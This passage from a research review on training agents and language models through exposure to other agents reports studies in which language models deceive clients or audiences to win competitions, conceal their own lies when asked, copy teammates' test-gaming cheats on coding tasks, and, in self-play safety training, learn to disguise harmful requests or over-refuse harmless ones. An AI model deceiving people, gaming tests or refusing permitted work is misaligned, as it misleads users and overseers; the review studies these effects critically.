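Their remedy is to reset the network, or just its last few layers, at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, and in many tasks it then exceeds its earlier level. Across a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the typical score of one standard algorithm from 501 to 656. In a staged programme, resets would partly undo the staging, because the network would relearn from a mixture of stored games with all the earlier partners, whatever order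 they first appeared in.

Nikishin and colleagues blamed the damage from heavy early training on overfitting to the first samples. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Klein, Luther and colleagues, more recent work attributes it to an early loss of plasticity, the network's ability to adapt to new data. Klein and colleagues doubt that frequent updates are the root cause, since networks also lose plasticity without them, but think that frequent updates amplify the problem.

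The two explanations have different consequences for the choice of first partners. If an agent overfits to whoever comes first, a designer can reduce the damage by starting with a varied group. If the network instead becomes worse at learning, even ideal first partners may leave it less able to adjust to the next ones. Changing partners often could make this worse, because Klein and colleagues find more evidence for changing data than for any other suspected cause. Applying their finding to staged exposure is still a guess, since the research they survey is mostly about agents that learn alone.

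Their definition of lost plasticity suggests a useful check. It takes the final error of a network that has been through earlier tasks and subtracts the error of a fresh network trained only on the last task. For a staged programme, the designer would train a new agent only with the last group of partners, for as long as the staged agent spent with them. If the new agent works better with that group, the earlier phases have hindered the staged agent's learning. The staged agent may still be better with everyone else, so the designer should also compare the two on the earlier partners and on strangers.

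### Planning a sequence

The safest rule is to keep training the agent with earlier partners after new ones arrive. A starting point is the replay method in Lifelong Hanabi, which takes half of the experience in each update from the current partner and half from all the earlier ones. If computing time allows, new games with frozen copies of the earlier partners are better than stored games, because the agent's behaviour will have changed since it played the stored ones. The designer should save the agent at the end of every phase and test each saved version with the same partners. If scores with earlier partners fall steadily, the new phase is too long or the share of earlier partners is too small.

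Every staged programme also needs a shuffled control, with the same total number of games against each kind of partner. These totals are less obvious when earlier partners remain in later phases. For example, a programme might have three groups of partners and three phases of a million games each. The first phase uses only group A, the second is split equally between A and B, and the third is half C, a quarter A and a quarter B. The control then needs 1.75 million games against A, 750,000 against B and 500,000 against C.

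| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase 2 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Phase 3 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 1,750,000 | 750,000 | 500,000 |

The correct control draws 58% of its partners from A, 25% from B and 17% from C throughout training. Giving each group a third of the games would change the amount of exposure to each group as well as the order.

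A designer with enough computing time can run the fuller experiment described earlier, which includes the reversed order and a retest after further training. If there is time for only one comparison, the shuffled control is more useful than the reversed order because shuffling is what the designer would otherwise use. If agents trained in stages do no better with held-out partners than agents trained in shuffled order, the designer should drop the stages and work on finding better partners.

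## Detecting learned exploitation and avoidance

Exposure to other agents can teach an agent to profit at their expense or to keep away from them. Either habit can raise the agent's reward, so the designer needs a separate way to detect each one and some idea of which partners and settings tend to produce it.

### Aggression when resources are scarce

Scarcity alone can lead two learners to attack each other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. Either player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

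After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed later in training, it almost always rose. This is some reason to let agents first meet where resources are plentiful. But each agent trained at a single level of scarcity, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents that learned to fire rarely would continue to do so if apples became scarcer.

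More experience of the other player had the opposite effect. Each agent learned from a store of its most recent 100,000 or one million steps, and agents with the larger store fired less. They also defected less in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues think that extra experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it, and that it helps wolves learn to hunt together. A larger store also holds experience with more old versions of the other player, so the variety of behaviour may have mattered as well as the amount of experience.

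Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. An agent with a small network may therefore be peaceful only because it can't aim, so a designer who scales up a well-behaved agent should test it again.

Total reward can hide this kind of aggression, because two players who keep removing each other both get some time alone with the apples and still score. Leibo and colleagues instead counted how often an agent fired while both players were in the game.

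### Deception in competition

A language model that competes for approval can gain by misleading the people who give it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful throughout.

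Another model, GPT-4o, then compared messages about 1,024 new items per task with the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second version.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
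| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The clearest rise was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which nearly tripled from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. One of its posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78. The trained model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version.

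Other effects are much smaller than they look as relative changes. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model three times and flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of pitches, a wider range than the rise attributed to training. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter. With a second simulated audience, which had ages and incomes instead of life stories, populism and misrepresentation again rose on average, but campaign disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

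El and Zou's results are too mixed to support their conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment", but they do show that this can happen despite an instruction to be truthful. The gain in persuasion was also real, since people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers could not check claims, so the model was not penalised for inventing the detail that a smartwatch case was made of silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things the simulation leaves out, might penalise such inventions.

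*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in direct competition. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders compete for a contract. Each has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limits, and the client chooses between them based only on their public statements. An auditor with access to the private profiles looks for false claims. After a session, a bidder reviews what both sides did and rewrites its own instructions, while its weights stay the same.

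When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models' win rates rose from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48% after they rewrote their instructions. The share of their statements that contained deception also rose, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok 4. But "drift" overstates this change, because the models had already deceived in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite, and each rewrote its instructions only once.

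Ying and colleagues argue that the bidders turned to deception even though honest strategies could win. They cite a group told to reflect with honesty in mind, in which Gemini won every contract. Only about 40% of this group's statements contained deception, yet its Gemini and Kimi K2 bidders averaged more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with under four for bidders that reflected without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims. These bidders seem to have packed more falsehoods into fewer statements, so their victories provide little evidence about whether honest strategies can win.

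When asked whether they had lied, bidders that had reflected freely or with honesty in mind identified all of their own deceptions. After reflection that encouraged deception, Gemini identified only 67% of its deceptions and Qwen 70%, and some bidders called their lies strategic necessities. The designer therefore needs an auditor with access to the facts.

Both experiments also leave out the usual penalty for lying: the victim finds out and goes elsewhere. One remedy would be to let clients learn the truth after each contract and remember it when they next choose. Neither study included this, and neither gave a model the same amount of practice without a rival, so it is hard to tell how much of the deception came from the competition itself.

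### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Teammates can also make an agent behave worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents read about their teammates' work in context while doing a task, and the experiments did not update their weights.

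Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task honestly. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

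A single accepted cheat in the record was usually enough to increase cheating. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, it raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Some of that 44% came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents who worked alone with this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not given the sentence.

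Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The accepted label may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent some code that passes. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68% although the code was the same, which suggests that the label matters. The 68% who still copied it point to the second explanation. So does another result, in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still read the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would help.

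Honest teammates could slow the spread of the cheat if they warned the team before the system accepted it. When the team chat contained a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team first.

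The habit carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. So the exposure affected behavior in a particular context much more than it affected any lasting disposition. Its effect on disposition could be larger if developers later trained models on records of accepted cheats.

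Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work. They do suggest an easy way to check whether an agent's honesty depends on its teammates, which is to test it alone and then again where it can see a teammate's accepted cheat.

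### Adversaries that make a model safer

Exposure to an adversary can also improve behaviour. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests, and requests that only look harmful, to make them harder to judge. The defender answers, and a separate judge model rewards it for giving safe answers, refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The attacker gains when the defender fails at any of these. Because both roles keep learning, the attacker has to look for new weaknesses as the defender repairs old ones.

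To see why this might work, suppose the judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, where anything below 0 is unsafe and a plain refusal gets 0.

1. The defender can always average 0 by refusing everything. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, it must therefore average at least 0.
2. If some request led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that request every time and push the average below 0.
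3. The attacker would then gain by changing strategy, so the game would not have been at an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, every answer must be safe.

The argument covers only what the judge can recognise as unsafe, and training may never reach an equilibrium, so the experiments are more informative. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B for both. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities. The first two columns show how often disguised harmful requests succeeded on two benchmarks, and the third shows how often the model helped with harmless requests that looked suspicious.

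| Training | Harmful requests, WildJailbreak | Harmful requests, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% |

Self-play made the model safer than fixed attacks did, but it also slightly increased needless refusals. More than a third of the attacks in the first column still succeeded. Needless refusals increased more in other models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of the harmless requests after self-play, down from 98.4%, and also became worse at following ordinary instructions. A version of Llama with its safety training removed became much safer but answered only 80.6% of harmless requests, down from 99.2%. Excessive refusal is a kind of avoidance, so a designer who trains against attackers should measure it alongside safety.

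Training against an opponent that keeps learning seems to matter because it keeps the attacks varied. When an attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. However, self-play without the added conversations also trained on about 50% more samples than the fixed-attack version, so some of its benefit may come from the extra training. Because one network plays both roles, it also learns to attack, and the designer should check that the finished model doesn't do so unless someone has assigned it the attacker role.

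The bidders in Ying and colleagues' study also faced adversaries, but they became more deceptive. The results probably differ because their client rewarded convincing claims it could not check, whereas the judge here punished unsafe answers directly. The choice of judge may therefore matter more than the choice of rival when a designer adds competition to a training programme.

### Refusing defectors

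Avoiding other agents is sometimes sensible. An agent that can leave a cheating partner is harder to exploit, and the threat of losing partners gives every agent a reason to cooperate. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), using agents that learned only from their own rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With random pairing, all the agents learned to defect. When each agent could choose its partner after seeing every other agent's last move, most of them eventually played tit for tat.

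At first the agents chose partners poorly and defected against everyone. After about 2,500 training episodes they had become better at finding cooperators, and they used this skill to exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes, the chosen agents began to retaliate and exploitation fell. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around 10,000 episodes, and the society had mostly settled by 15,000. At 4,000 episodes, the agents strongly preferred cooperative partners because they could exploit them. A designer who stopped training then could mistake this preference for a good sign, so tests should measure how agents treat their partners as well as which partners they choose.

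Partner choice also hurt agents that punished defectors. Agents saw only each other's last move, so one that defected to punish a defector looked like any other defector in the next round. Anastassacos and colleagues found that these punishers lost partners, while unconditional cooperators kept theirs and earned the most for part of the training. Yet the cooperators depended on the punishers to keep defectors in check. A longer record that showed what each agent's partner had done first would let others tell punishment from exploitation.

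Longer memories did help in a larger experiment. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, each agent chose which neighbours to play with and whether to cooperate or defect. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, defecting against a cooperator earned *b* points, and players otherwise earned nothing.

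The agents came to prefer cooperative neighbours. Early in training, pairs of neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77% of the time, and pairs of defectors 45% of the time. Cooperators formed clusters, and those at the edge tended to refuse to play with the defectors next to them. At *b* = 1.20, nearly 99% of agents ended up cooperating, but at *b* = 1.26 only 29% did. Memory mattered most near the value of *b* at which cooperation dropped. When *b* rose from 1.20 to 1.22, cooperation held up among agents that remembered four rounds, but fell from 64% to 19% among agents that saw only the latest round.

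Refusal was unusually easy in this game because a cooperator earned nothing from a defector whether it played or refused, and refusing deprived the defector of *b* points. Agents may be slower to refuse when even a bad partner is worth something, such as when nobody else is available. Ren and Zeng also trained each agent on a signal that compared its result with the average earned across the population by agents that had made the other choice, rather than purely on its own rewards. This may have helped cooperation spread.

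### Shunning strangers and groups

Choosing partners becomes harmful when an agent relies on the wrong clues. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that choose partners in a social dilemma. Statistical discrimination means judging a partner by an easily visible trait that happens to go with good behaviour, instead of by the behaviour itself.

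To see why reward encourages agents to choose partners by a visible trait instead of past behaviour, suppose that 45 of 50 red agents cooperate, but only 15 of 50 blue ones do. An agent that chooses at random finds a cooperator 60% of the time. Always choosing red raises this to 90%, and colour is easy to see. Learning to read each candidate's past behaviour is much harder and would raise it to 100% at best, so the agent is likely to keep choosing by colour. It then rejects the 15 blue cooperators and accepts the 5 red defectors, and because it no longer plays with blue agents, it can't discover that some of them cooperate.

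Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that agents discriminated less when the population they trained in was less biased. Agents also discriminated less when they had recurrent networks, which can carry information from one moment to the next. But every kind of agent in the study, including those with recurrent networks, still showed substantial bias after training in a biased population.

A staged programme can create this problem by accident. If the reliable partners in the first phase all come from one laboratory and the exploiters in a later phase all come from another, any visible difference between the two laboratories' agents predicts who will cheat. The designer can prevent this by including cooperators and defectors from every source in each phase. Giving the same partner different appearances in different games would be even better, so that appearance doesn't predict who will cheat.

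The designer can find out what an agent has learned by offering it a choice of partners and noting which ones it accepts. The fixed probes described earlier show how an agent treats a partner it already has. In this test, the candidates also differ in their records, and the last column applies to candidates from the group that the agent avoids.

| Candidate | Healthy refusal | Shunning strangers | Shunning a group |
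|---|---|---|---|
| Has always cooperated | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Has always defected | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Has defected only against defectors | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Has no record | Gives it a try | Refuses | Refuses |

The most direct test for group bias is to offer the agent two candidate partners with identical records but different appearances. An unbiased agent should choose each about half the time. Adding a candidate that used to defect but has since cooperated for a long time tests whether the agent reconsiders past defectors, which matters because an agent that never does will run out of partners as mistakes accumulate.

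### Staying out of each other's way

Robots that share a space have to avoid collisions without withdrawing from the task. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues studied this in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using small racing drones that fly at up to 22 metres per second. Opponents were invisible in the first stage of training and became visible and solid later, which presumably let a drone learn the course before it had to avoid other drones.

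The drones trained in simulation against a league of opponents that included their own earlier versions, drones that had learned to fly alone, and drones from groups that had learned together. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league-trained drones had roughly half as many collisions as drones that had trained alone. They were barely slower, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 4.93 for the solo-trained drones, so they were not avoiding collisions by hanging back.

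Drones that had trained only with one fixed group flew almost without collisions in that group, because each had settled into its own line around the course. When four copies of the same drone raced each other, they all tried to fly the same line and completed only about 60% of the race on average. Four copies of a league-trained drone completed about 90%. The drones from the fixed group had learned a convention about who flies where that was specific to their group, much like the lever pullers and cooks in earlier experiments.

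Geles and colleagues also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows the average share of a three-lap race that each side completed before crashing or finishing.

| Race | League-trained drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper (4 races) | 92% | 58% |

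The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race. There was one mid-air contact between a drone and Schaepper's aircraft in the one-against-one races, and none in the races with three drones. Schaepper mostly crashed into gates or lost control while trying to catch up. The low number of contacts is encouraging, but there were only nine races, and the drones were usually in front, where they had little need to avoid the person behind them. The races therefore test the drones' ability to give way less than the completion rates suggest. The drones also received the exact position and speed of every competitor from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew by the video from an onboard camera.

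Safety declined as more drones raced together. When eight copies raced at once, twice as many as in training, the league-trained drones completed 56% of the course on average. Solo-trained drones still won the most races because they were fast when they didn't crash, so a designer who counted only wins would have chosen the most dangerous drones. The main comparison between training methods varied the opponents but not the stages, so it is good evidence for training against a varied league but doesn't show whether starting with invisible opponents helped.

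## Training language models through social interaction

Most of the cooking, card-playing and hunting agents described so far began training as random networks. A language model has already been trained on a large amount of text, including text about bargains, feuds and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and usually has had further training in being helpful. Social training shifts the model's existing tendency to cooperate, so the designer has to measure that tendency first.

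Language models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams of five identical models played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each team votes on its move. With no social training, teams of Qwen3-14B cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, while teams of Llama-3.1-8B cooperated in 62% to 70%, depending on the story used to present the game.

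A high starting rate of cooperation can also be poor evidence of goodwill. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the small model SmolLM2 trained only to predict text. The model cooperated in more than 99% of decisions in five dilemmas, whatever the payoffs. Yet in the Traveler's Dilemma, where both players do well if both name high numbers, it named nearly the lowest number allowed. This looks more like a fixed preference for certain answers than goodwill.

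Exposure to other agents can affect a language model through its weights or its prompt. Training on games the model has played makes a lasting change to its weights, while past rounds, teammates' messages or written lessons in the prompt change its behaviour only as long as they remain there. Madmoun and Lahlou's game curriculum worked entirely through the prompt, as did the copying of cheats that Vaid observed.

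### Selfish play from ordinary training

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several small models in three ten-round games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not just recall the game. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each knows what the items are worth to the other.

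The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. In each round the players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to what they claimed.

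If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100 points. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so both average 50 points a round under this arrangement. It requires each player to believe the other's message and to trust that the other will also claim nothing when holding the losing hand.

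When the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained with copies of themselves and each was rewarded only for its own points, they all ended at or near the selfish score in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they had started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins, so a designer who read only the messages would have thought they were quite cooperative.

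### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues got better results by changing the update rule. Ordinary training strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, which here means how much more the agent earned from that round onwards than it did in other games with the same random draws. Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small networks, adds a second term. The credit for the agent's action in round *t* is

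*Aₜ* + βγ *Bₜ* Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} *Aₖ*,

where *A* is the agent's advantage and *B* is its partner's. The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The constant β sets the strength of the added term.

For example, suppose βγ is 1 and an action gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its partner an advantage of 2. If the agent has been doing well and the sum is +2, the credit is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, so training makes the action more likely. If the agent has been doing badly and the sum is −2, the credit is −1 − 2 × 2 = −5, so training makes it less likely. Over many games, this teaches the agent something like tit for tat. But if β is too large, agents can earn credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

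The agents trained half the time with current copies of themselves and half the time with stored earlier versions. The table shows average points per round in the two splitting games for Qwen-2.5-7B. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and defector follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, both are models. Piche and colleagues trained the cooperator on the players' total points and the defector on its own points.

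| Agent and partner | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: partner | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with its copy | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a defector | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a defector | 68.3 | 141.7 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
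| Defector with its copy | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

By Lerer and Peysakhovich's measures, a partner earns 16.2 points more by cooperating with the Advantage Alignment agent than by defecting in Split No-Comm, and 7.1 more in Trust-and-Split. Against a defector, the agent scores only 0.5 and 1.3 points less, respectively, than it would by defecting, while the unconditional cooperator scores 14.2 and 10.0 less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies and cooperators and lost to a defector only in the first round.

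However, the agents took advantage of unconditional cooperators in both splitting games. They were less greedy than pure defectors, but a partner that never retaliated still ended up with less than they did. This behavior does not meet the earlier definition of a cooperative disposition.

The averages also combine two quite different outcomes, because two of the eight training runs in each splitting game ended in selfish play. If those two runs scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The method failed on another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed in all three runs. Piche and colleagues had not tuned the settings for that model.

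#### What the partners contributed

The stored partners did not produce cooperation by themselves. With β set to zero, agents that still trained with their earlier versions became selfish in all three games. With Advantage Alignment but no stored versions, agents scored 83 in Split No-Comm instead of 111, but removing the stored versions made little difference in the other two games. The stored partners were all earlier versions of one agent. Piche and colleagues did not try a pool that included random fixed strategies, so the selfish outcome doesn't contradict the results of Weis and colleagues, whose small networks learned to cooperate in such a pool.

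When the training partner was frozen, its behavior strongly affected what the model learned. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model, rewarded only for its own points, against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS accepted this. The same learning method produced cooperation against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, because that agent retaliated against greed. GPT-OSS is a 2025 model and was doing little reasoning, so newer models may be harder to fool, but designers should be careful about using any frozen, trusting model as a first partner.

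Telling an untrained model to play tit for tat worked fairly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the splitting games, where it is less obvious what counts as cooperating.

### Rewarding moral choices

A designer can instead reward the behaviour directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned the small model Gemma2-2b in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it saw only the previous round. Its main partner played tit for tat, and the actions were neutrally named "action1" and "action2". The table shows four of the rewards.

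| Reward | Behaviour learned with tit for tat |
|---|---|
| The model's own points | Defects |
| A penalty for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated | Almost never does so, and mostly cooperates |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperates |
| Own points plus the penalty | Cooperates about half the time, and mostly avoids the penalty |

The first row is surprising, because steady cooperation scores higher than steady defection against tit for tat in a long game. The likely reason is that each choice was rewarded only for the points from that round, so the retaliation in the next round did not count against it. Training against an opponent that retaliates does little to teach cooperation if the reward for each choice leaves out later rounds.

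Tennant and colleagues also trained some models with a selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second. These models became much more cooperative, but they still fell further short of the moral standards than models trained only with the moral reward. The partner's strategy stayed the same while the reward changed, so this experiment tests successive rewards rather than successive partners. The study did not include the reverse sequence, which would show whether moral training survives later selfish training and would probably be more useful to developers.

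#### How far the behaviour carried over

Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four games that were not used in training, with a partner that acted at random and with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". Models trained with the penalty kept to their norm in nearly every case and mostly defected after a defection. Models trained on total points cooperated regardless of the partner's actions or the payoffs. In a game where mutual "defection" gives each player 4 points and mutual "cooperation" only 1, a model that had learned to maximise the total would have switched to defection.

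Other tests raise doubts about what the models had learned. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original action names, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The models had evidently learned to choose partly by an action's name or position instead of its consequences. The new names "action3" and "action4" keep the old order, so the models' success in new games may partly reflect a preference for the first option.

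The behaviour persisted when the prompt described the payoffs in prose. It became much closer to random when the prompt gave no payoffs and offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. A person could easily carry the behaviour over from the original game to this choice, and a model that can't has not acquired a general habit of cooperating.

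### Fine-tuning and long memories

Developers usually train a language model in several stages before it plays any games. The model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and is later rewarded for answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Liu and colleagues compared models saved after each of these stages in seven model families, for a total of 21 models.

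Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. The prompt showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the longer history was visible, averaged over the six games in which players choose between two actions.

| Model saved after | Change with the longer history | Families in which cooperation fell |
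|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| Preference or reward training | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

The final decline is 9.8 points larger than that of the raw models, and supervised fine-tuning accounts for 6.9 of those points. The further increase in the decline after the last stage is small enough to be chance variation between model families. InternLM2 is an exception, since its raw model lost 7.6 points and its fine-tuned versions lost less than 3.

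Liu and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may explain the decline. One player cooperates less after a partner defects, the partner responds by doing the same, and neither readily starts cooperating again. A longer history could make this worse because each defection stays in view for forty rounds instead of two. If so, these models have the same weakness as strict reciprocators, which can't restore mutual cooperation after a single mistake.

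But the comparison with raw models probably exaggerates the damage. Raw SmolLM2 almost always cooperated, and its rate did not change with the longer history, as expected of a model that gives the same answer whatever the input. Raw models from two other families also cooperated nearly all the time in most of the games. Fine-tuning may have made such models respond to the game, including to their partners' defections, as well as making them less generous.

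The stages here are stages of training on text and rewards, and Liu and colleagues did not train any model with a planned series of partners. The stages always came in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from the effect of doing it first. In the games, every model played only with copies of itself, so moving to a later stage changed both the player and its partners. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary post-training affects cooperation, but it provides no evidence about which partners a model should meet first.

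Liu and colleagues followed seven successive versions in one model family. Training the model to follow instructions, which came after the human-preference stage, raised cooperation in the long-history condition from 39% to 53% across five games, although nothing in that stage was aimed at cooperation. A later stage could presumably lower cooperation just as easily, so a designer has reason to test again after any later training.

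Single decisions poorly predicted behavior in repeated play. In the public goods game, models from the last stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than supervised models when they made one isolated choice, but slightly less often over 200 rounds with the long history.

### One trained agent among untrained ones

Hsing and colleagues use seed agents that influence others only through the prompt. In their Red-Black Game, two teams of five models play ten rounds. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Before each round, the members of each team take turns discussing the choice and then vote.

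To make a seed, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperating in thousands of games. They kept examples that appealed to the common good, discarded those that threatened retaliation, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples. One seed among four untrained Qwen models raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game that the seed had not trained on. Fine-tuning on general reasoning examples had no such effect. Five models trained that way cooperated in only 31% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for five seeds.

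Some of the increase comes from the seed's own vote. If five untrained models each independently vote to cooperate 36% of the time, a majority for cooperation forms in 25% of rounds. If one of the five is replaced by a seed that always votes to cooperate, only two of the other four need to do the same, and a majority forms in 45% of rounds even though the other four are no more likely to cooperate than before. With three seeds, the team always cooperates. Results for teams with one or two seeds are therefore much better evidence of persuasion than results for teams with more.

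Hsing and colleagues tested this by letting the seed announce its vote without giving reasons. Cooperation with one such seed was 38%, so the arguments account for about two thirds of the original gain. They also found that persuasion worked in both directions. After a single seed had spoken, 61 intended votes changed towards cooperation and 28 changed away from it.

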